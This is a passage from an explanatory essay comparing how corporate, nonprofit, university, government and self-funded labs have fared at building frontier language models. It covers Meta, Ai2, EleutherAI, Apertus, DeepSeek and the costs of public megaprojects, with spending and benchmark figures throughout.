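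Six weeks later Meta launched Muse Wonder, which it had trained in a data centre that uses about as much power as a large power station produces. Wang called the new models "true frontier models". In Meta's own tests they matched or beat the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they had not yet been independently tested when Ina Fried reported on them in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). If the results hold up, Meta took about 16 months to catch up from well behind. Google and Meta both got closer to the front after they copied the start-ups' concentration on one goal, which they could do without copying the legal forms or the founders' worries about safety.

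The choices Amazon and Apple made support the view that rich companies without a strong belief in AGI had other uses for their money. Both had profitable businesses and could buy AI from others, and neither clearly tried to lead and failed. Amazon had sold a talking assistant, Alexa, since 2014, but Goldstein and Salib do not list Amazon among the companies with a plausible claim to the world's best model. It invested in Anthropic and OpenAI, and it earns money by renting out chips whichever lab wins. Apple postponed a major improvement to its assistant, Siri, in 2025, and in January 2026 it agreed to base its next models on Google's Gemini.

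### Mission-led labs that never led

Many mission-led start-ups did not reach the frontier. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, helped found Inflection AI in 2022 as a public benefit corporation. It raised about $1.5 billion, more than donors originally pledged to OpenAI, but within two years Microsoft had hired most of its staff.

Luan left Google in 2022 to co-found Adept, which wanted to build AI that could do anything a person can do on a computer. In January 2024 Adept said one of its models was the third most capable in the world at working with both images and text, behind two that were 10 to 20 times bigger. Adept had talent, focus and a belief in AGI, but it had far less compute than the leaders, and Luan decided not to compete on size. He told Latent Space that the largest companies would soon turn basic language models into a commodity, so Adept would concentrate on software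 agents for businesses. Amazon hired him and much of his team that summer.

OpenAI's bet looks safer in hindsight than it was. In December 2018 Musk, who knew the lab well, gave it no chance of staying relevant beside Google. Anthropic recalls that in 2019 it still seemed possible that language models would stall on logical reasoning or long-term memory. OpenAI had similar hopes for robotics, but had closed its robotics team by 2021.

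Luck would also produce a few very successful companies. If 20 start-ups each committed everything to a different idea, and each idea had a 10% chance of success, there would be an 88% chance that at least one succeeded. The winner would look far-sighted even if its founders had judged no better than the rest. Anthropic's success makes pure luck less likely, because members of the same team did well twice. However, by 2021 they already knew that building larger models had worked, and they knew from experience how to train one.

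## How far have nonprofit, public and self-funded labs got?

In 2018, a nonprofit could still have one of the best language models in the world. That February the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, published ELMo, which set records on six standard language tests. Training it took two weeks on three graphics cards made for video games. Nonprofits and universities still train language models, but their models now usually trail the leading ones by a year or more. The lab that got closest without ordinary investors was DeepSeek, a Chinese company funded by the profits of its founder's hedge fund until 2026.

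The table compares five organisations that have relied mainly on donations or public money. Their chips differ in speed, so the chip-hours are only roughly comparable.

| Organisation | Money | Best-known large model | Compute for that model | Level at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | $145 million spent in 2024 | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, December 2025 | At least 1.4 million chip-hours | 12–18 months behind |
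| EleutherAI | Under $3 million a year | GPT-NeoX-20B, February 2022 | 96 chips | A ninth of GPT-3's size, 20 months later |
| BigScience | Computing grant of about €3 million | BLOOM, July 2022 | About 1.1 million chip-hours | GPT-3's size, two years later |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Public computing grant | Apertus 70B, September 2025 | Over 6 million chip-hours | Nearly three years behind |
| LawZero | About $30 million at its launch | None at this scale | – | – |

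### The Allen Institute and its main donor

Ai2's spending rose from $43.6 million in 2021 to $145.4 million in 2024, when donations made up 99% of its income, according to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*. Ai2 could afford to pay its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, about $2.1 million that year, but Anthropic's compute alone cost 17 times Ai2's entire budget. That budget also had to cover projects on wildlife, illegal fishing and climate.

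Ai2 trained its Olmo 3 Think 32B model in about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. It spent about nine of those days on post-training, running each stage several times with different settings. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes the research that produced the method. It also excludes about 4.9 million chip-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, which Ai2 used to generate and filter training examples, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). That is more than three times the chip-hours of the 56-day run, although Frontier's chips are older and slower.

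The result was a good model for its size. In Ai2's tests, the improved Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 78% on problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, against 71% for Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 58%, against 67% for Qwen. Ai2 had used only about a sixth as much training text as Alibaba, but some of its later training examples came from Qwen models, so it saved money partly by building on Alibaba's work. The best commercial models were far ahead. On the hardest of the science questions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 92% a month earlier, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 59% in June 2024.

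Farhadi left in March 2026 because he wanted to work on the largest models. Bill Hilf, the chairman of Ai2's board, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". He said the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of charitable money. Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi, along with Ai2's chief operating officer and Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who had co-led the Olmo project.

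Ai2's main donor, the Fund for Science and Technology, was also changing its priorities. The fund, which has $3.1 billion and grew out of instructions that Allen left, planned to replace its general yearly support with grants for particular proposals. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that it would probably favour practical uses of AI over building open models, though the fund said it was still developing its strategies. Even if it had wanted to fund a frontier lab, it did not have enough money. Giving away 5% of its wealth each year would provide about $155 million for all its causes, and the entire $3.1 billion would have covered about four weeks of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026.

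Ai2 still trains open models. The NSF, the US government's science funding agency, is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a five-year project that builds them for scientists. In November 2026 Google gave Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change (Bishop 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). The language models Ai2 released at the end of that month have only 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 kept them small so that researchers can study how abilities develop during training. Peter Clark, the interim chief executive, said in an Ai2 interview (2026) that a nonprofit is free to work on problems "not tied to short-term outcomes".

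### EleutherAI, LawZero and the donors

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted an open alternative to GPT-3. The group trained GPT-NeoX-20B on chips from the cloud company CoreWeave and became a nonprofit in early 2023. By 2025 it had stopped trying to build the largest open models because others had far more money, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). It turned to maintaining training datasets and studying how models make decisions. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tripled or quadrupled the pay of staff they hired away.

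When EleutherAI's head, Stella Biderman, asks major foundations for money, they ask her, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" Donors held back because they worried that the charity might become a company, so OpenAI's conversion may have made it harder for later nonprofits to raise money. A prominent venture capitalist promised to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, more than 30 times its annual budget, if it gave up its charitable status, but Biderman refused. This is one grantee's account, however, and the investor might not have managed to raise the money.

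Donors have given large sums to AI research, but seldom to labs that train large models. In 2018 Stephen Schwarzman, head of the investment firm Blackstone, gave MIT $350 million for a college of computing. That was more than two and a half times the total OpenAI's nonprofit raised from donors. From 2015 Open Philanthropy, which is largely funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave tens of millions of dollars to projects that studied what AI might achieve and how it might go wrong.

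By 2025 several funders saw little point in competing with companies. Mike Kubzansky, who runs the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network, told the Chronicle that donors "can't play on the capital expenditure turf" and should fund work such as systems for auditing models. In 2024 Omidyar Network had bought a stake in Anthropic, a frontier lab, aiming to maintain the company's ethical commitments.

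LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, is working on a system that, instead of pursuing goals, would estimate how likely statements are to be true. A company could use it to block another AI's actions when they seemed too likely to cause harm. Although LawZero doesn't need customers, it may still need frontier compute. Bengio told the Guardian at the launch that such a guardrail has to be at least as intelligent as the AI it checks. He hoped early results would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale this requires.

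### Universities and government supercomputers

In 2021 and 2022, about a thousand researchers built the language model BLOOM through BigScience, a project coordinated by the company Hugging Face. French public agencies gave them time on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris, where the final training run used 384 chips for about three and a half months. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3, and could write in 46 human languages. By the time it came out, Google had used about six and a half times as much compute to train its PaLM model. Anyone can still download BLOOM, but BigScience was a temporary workshop and left no permanent staff or budget to train a successor.

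ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which granted the computing time (*Apertus*, 2025). Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) report in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that training the largest version took about three months and over 6 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would have cost about $12 million.

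*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta used about 6.4 million chip-hours for Llama 3 70B, a model from April 2024. Apertus is the same size and used a similar amount of compute. But Llama 3 70B scored about 82% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Apertus scored 70% in Ai2's tests, the same score OpenAI had reported for GPT-3.5, its leading model of 2022. Compute therefore can't explain all of the gap. The Swiss team had other priorities, such as respecting website owners' wishes about AI training and covering more than a thousand languages, and it did not train the first version to reason step by step.

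Public ownership doesn't explain the gap either. K2-V2, from a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, scored 64% on the science questions in Ai2's tests. Apertus, a model of the same size, scored 28%, barely better than guessing.

Training a large model on a shared supercomputer is also awkward. Apertus used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 main chips in Alps, which also serves weather and climate researchers. Engineers had to manually reassign parts of the machine between projects. When software on Alps checked many websites for their owners' permissions, the traffic looked like a cyberattack and set off internet providers' alarms.

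By September 2026, Apertus had been downloaded more than four million times, but its largest original version was still well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning, according to Ibrahim's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026). Version 1.5, from July 2026, can also process images and audio. The developers trained the existing 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion fragments of data, as *Apertus v1.5 8B* explains, which cost far less than starting again with 15 trillion. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

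The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, came closer to the frontier in September 2023 with Falcon 180B. It used about 7 million chip-hours on the model, whose results mostly fell between those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released six months earlier. The institute's later models have been smaller, and the largest that Lu and colleagues list has 34 billion parameters.

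Singapore's SEA-LION project adapted one of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models to Southeast Asian languages. This took about 76,000 chip-hours, roughly 1% of what Meta needed to train Llama 3 70B from scratch. But a government that does this depends on companies continuing to release good models.

### DeepSeek and its hedge fund

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had already spent around 1 billion yuan on a supercomputer with about 10,000 Nvidia chips. DeepSeek therefore had an owner with plenty of hardware and no need for quick profits.

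DeepSeek's published cost for its V3 model, $5.576 million, is what it would have cost to rent chips for 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 an hour. That covers the initial training on text, the extension to longer documents and post-training. It leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the 2,048 chips used, which would have cost about $60 million at $30,000 each. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on chips in total. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1, its first well-known reasoning model, cost another $294,000, which also excludes the research behind it.

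By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models, much closer than any of the nonprofit or university models in the table. Liang's money worked much like a very large donation, except that he kept ownership and could sell shares later.

He did so in June 2026, when DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round. Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Most of the other investors had to commit their money for at least five years, without votes, through a partnership that he manages. Only China's state AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights, The Decoder reports. The research firm Sacra gives DeepSeek's valuation as about 351 billion yuan. At that valuation, the outside investors' 30 billion yuan bought less than 9% of the company.

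Competition seems to have prompted the change, which Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising*, trace to Anthropic's Mythos model. By then DeepSeek had annualized revenue of at least $400 million, much less than the sum it wanted to raise. It soon planned a second round of the same size, but told prospective investors in July that it was suspending the deal, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. Sacra cites an unconfirmed Crunchbase report that DeepSeek raised $15.9 billion in October.

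DeepSeek's history suggests that in early 2025 a lab could get within months of the frontier without outside investors, but that a year later even DeepSeek's rich owner thought he needed them. He still gave up very little control, like Anthropic's founders before him.

### How governments pay for big science

The most expensive government supercomputers running in early 2025, Frontier and El Capitan in the United States, cost about $600 million each. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware of xAI's Colossus cost $7 billion. They also found that the performance of companies' leading systems grew 2.7-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. Over six years, that difference would increase companies' advantage about eightfold. Government supercomputers are also used for work other than AI, and El Capitan is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons.

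Governments have spent far more on other projects:

- CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has a budget of about $1.4 billion a year. That was more than three times what Anthropic spent on compute in 2023, but only a little over half of what it spent in 2024.
- ITER, an international fusion reactor under construction in France, will cost more than €20 billion by its managers' estimates, about four times the original figure.
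- The Apollo programme cost the United States about $257 billion in 2020 dollars between 1960 and 1973, or a little under $20 billion a year. Anthropic spent nearly $19 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026.

A public AI lab with CERN's budget could have competed with Anthropic in 2023, but by 2026 it would have needed a budget closer to the Apollo program's.

ITER shows a different problem, which is delay. Its members signed their agreement in 2006, and its managers now expect research to begin in 2034. AI chips lose about 28% of their value a year, so chips bought five years before their building was ready would lose about four-fifths of their value before they were used. Fixed grants also suit AI badly. If the cost of leading training runs grows 2.4-fold a year, the share covered by a grant paid in equal yearly instalments falls by about 97% between the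 first year and the fifth.

Current public programmes are larger than those behind BLOOM and Apertus, but they don't amount to a frontier lab. In 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. An equal split would give each gigafactory about €4 billion, much of it from companies, and many users would share the machines. The US project that supports Ai2 has about $30 million a year.

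Lu and colleagues, some of whom worked on Apertus and SEA-LION, doubt that governments can compete effectively where a few companies already dominate. They cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have 88% of the market for selling businesses access to models. They suggest that public models may do more good where companies have little incentive to serve people well, for example in languages with few speakers.

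### What a frontier budget might have done

No nonprofit or public body has tried to build a leading model with a frontier lab's budget. The models that nonprofits and public bodies have built on small budgets are only weak evidence that they couldn't lead with billions of dollars. Olmo's results against Qwen suggest that a nonprofit can train a model about as well as a large company can when the models are the same size.

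Nonprofits look less successful when whole organisations are compared. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent about three to four times as much in 2025 as Ai2 did in 2024, and their models came considerably closer to the frontier. But they concentrated on building such models, while Ai2 split its money among many projects, so focus may matter as much as legal form.

Supporters of the economic explanation can reply that the lack of large budgets supports their view. Donors and governments have had a decade to fund a nonprofit or public frontier lab, and GPT-3 had shown by 2020 that bigger models were better. How well a nonprofit would have spent the money matters little if it can't raise it. Allen left billions of dollars partly for AI, but his foundation seems likely to fund practical projects rather than a frontier lab.

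This reply is persuasive for charities from about 2024, when a single leading lab's yearly compute began to cost billions of dollars. It is weaker for earlier years, because Schwarzman's gift to MIT was larger than the roughly $200 million that GPT-3 and GPT-4 together cost to develop, so at least one donor could have paid for both. Donors had the money but preferred to spend it on other things, and after 2019 OpenAI's example also gave some of them reason to worry. A nonprofit with stronger safeguards against conversion to a for-profit might have persuaded them more easily.

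The lack of government budgets for frontier AI is weak evidence that governments couldn't afford it, since the United States paid for Apollo. Governments build particle accelerators because no investor will, but in AI private money arrived first, and a finance minister could reasonably ask why taxpayers should duplicate it. The companies' success in raising money may therefore be part of the reason there is no public frontier lab.
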